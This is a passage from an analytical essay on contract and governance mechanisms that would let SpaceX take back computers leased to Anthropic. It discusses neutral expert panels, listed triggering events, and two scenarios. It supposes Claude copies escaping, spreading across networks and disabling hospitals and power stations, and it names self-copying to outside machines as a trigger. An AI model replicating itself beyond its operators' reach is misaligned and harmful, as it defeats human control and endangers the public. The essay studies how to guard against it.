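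A neutral decision-maker would answer much of this objection. Large construction contracts often name a standing panel of experts to settle disputes while work continues, and SpaceX and Anthropic could appoint a similar panel of people who know AI safety. International arbitration bodies can already appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two. In a true emergency, the contract could let SpaceX suspend the service first and require the panel to review the decision within hours.

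Anthropic has given outsiders some power over its pursuit of the same goal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of its directors. The trust is part of Anthropic's structure, so SpaceX could not be expected to accept it as a neutral judge. Unlike Musk's condition, however, the trust at least separates the decision about humanity's interests from the people who stand to profit.

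It would also help if the contract listed the events that would justify taking the computers back, such as a model copying itself to outside machines, or Anthropic refusing to withdraw a model that had failed an agreed safety test. No list would include every unforeseen danger, so the parties could add a general clause that only the neutral panel could invoke. They could also agree that any machines SpaceX took back must stand idle, or that a third party would receive the rent, so that SpaceX could not profit from its own decision.

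A government has a different advantage because it can reach every supplier at once. But Anthropic complained that the June order against Fable and Mythos gave no specifics, so public decision-makers, too, need written criteria and an appeals process. A government may also be slow when speed matters, which is the best argument for leaving suppliers some emergency power.

### A catastrophe and a disputed case

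Suppose copies of a Claude model break into companies' networks and spread from one to another, disabling hospitals and power stations, and Anthropic's engineers cannot stop them. Musk's condition would plainly apply, so his July promise would be no reason to wait, and hardly anyone would blame SpaceX for switching off its machines without notice. If SpaceX were wrong, it might owe Anthropic damages, but Anthropic's losses would be small compared with the harm SpaceX had reason to fear.

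The reserved right would add less here than it seems to, because Anthropic would presumably also want the machines off and would ask SpaceX to do it. The right would matter if Anthropic denied the problem or had lost control of its software, since SpaceX could still cut the power. Even then, SpaceX could stop only the copies running on its machines. Claude also runs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the escaped copies would be on other people's computers. The suppliers would have to act together, probably under a government order.

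Suppose that a criminal gang uses Claude to attack a hospital chain, which has to cancel operations for a week. Anthropic bans the gang's accounts and says that other companies' models could have done the same work. Its critics answer that its safeguards were too weak. In a similar real case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic detected the campaign from its own records of customers' use.

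People could disagree about how nearly every word of Musk's condition applies to the hospital case. The gang chose the targets, though Claude may have carried out most of the steps. The attack was serious for the patients, but many people would hesitate to call it harm to humanity. SpaceX would have little evidence of its own, because the gang's conversations with Claude would be in Anthropic's logs. Under terms like Google's standard ones, Anthropic would have a day to correct the problem and could point out that it had already banned the accounts. Taking back the data centre would harm millions of customers who had done nothing wrong and wouldn't stop the gang from using another model.

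SpaceX would also have time to give notice, so an immediate cut-off would break the July promise. Musk could reply that the promise never covered harm to humanity. If SpaceX then used the machines to train Grok, outsiders could not reliably tell whether he had acted to protect the public or to hurt a competitor.
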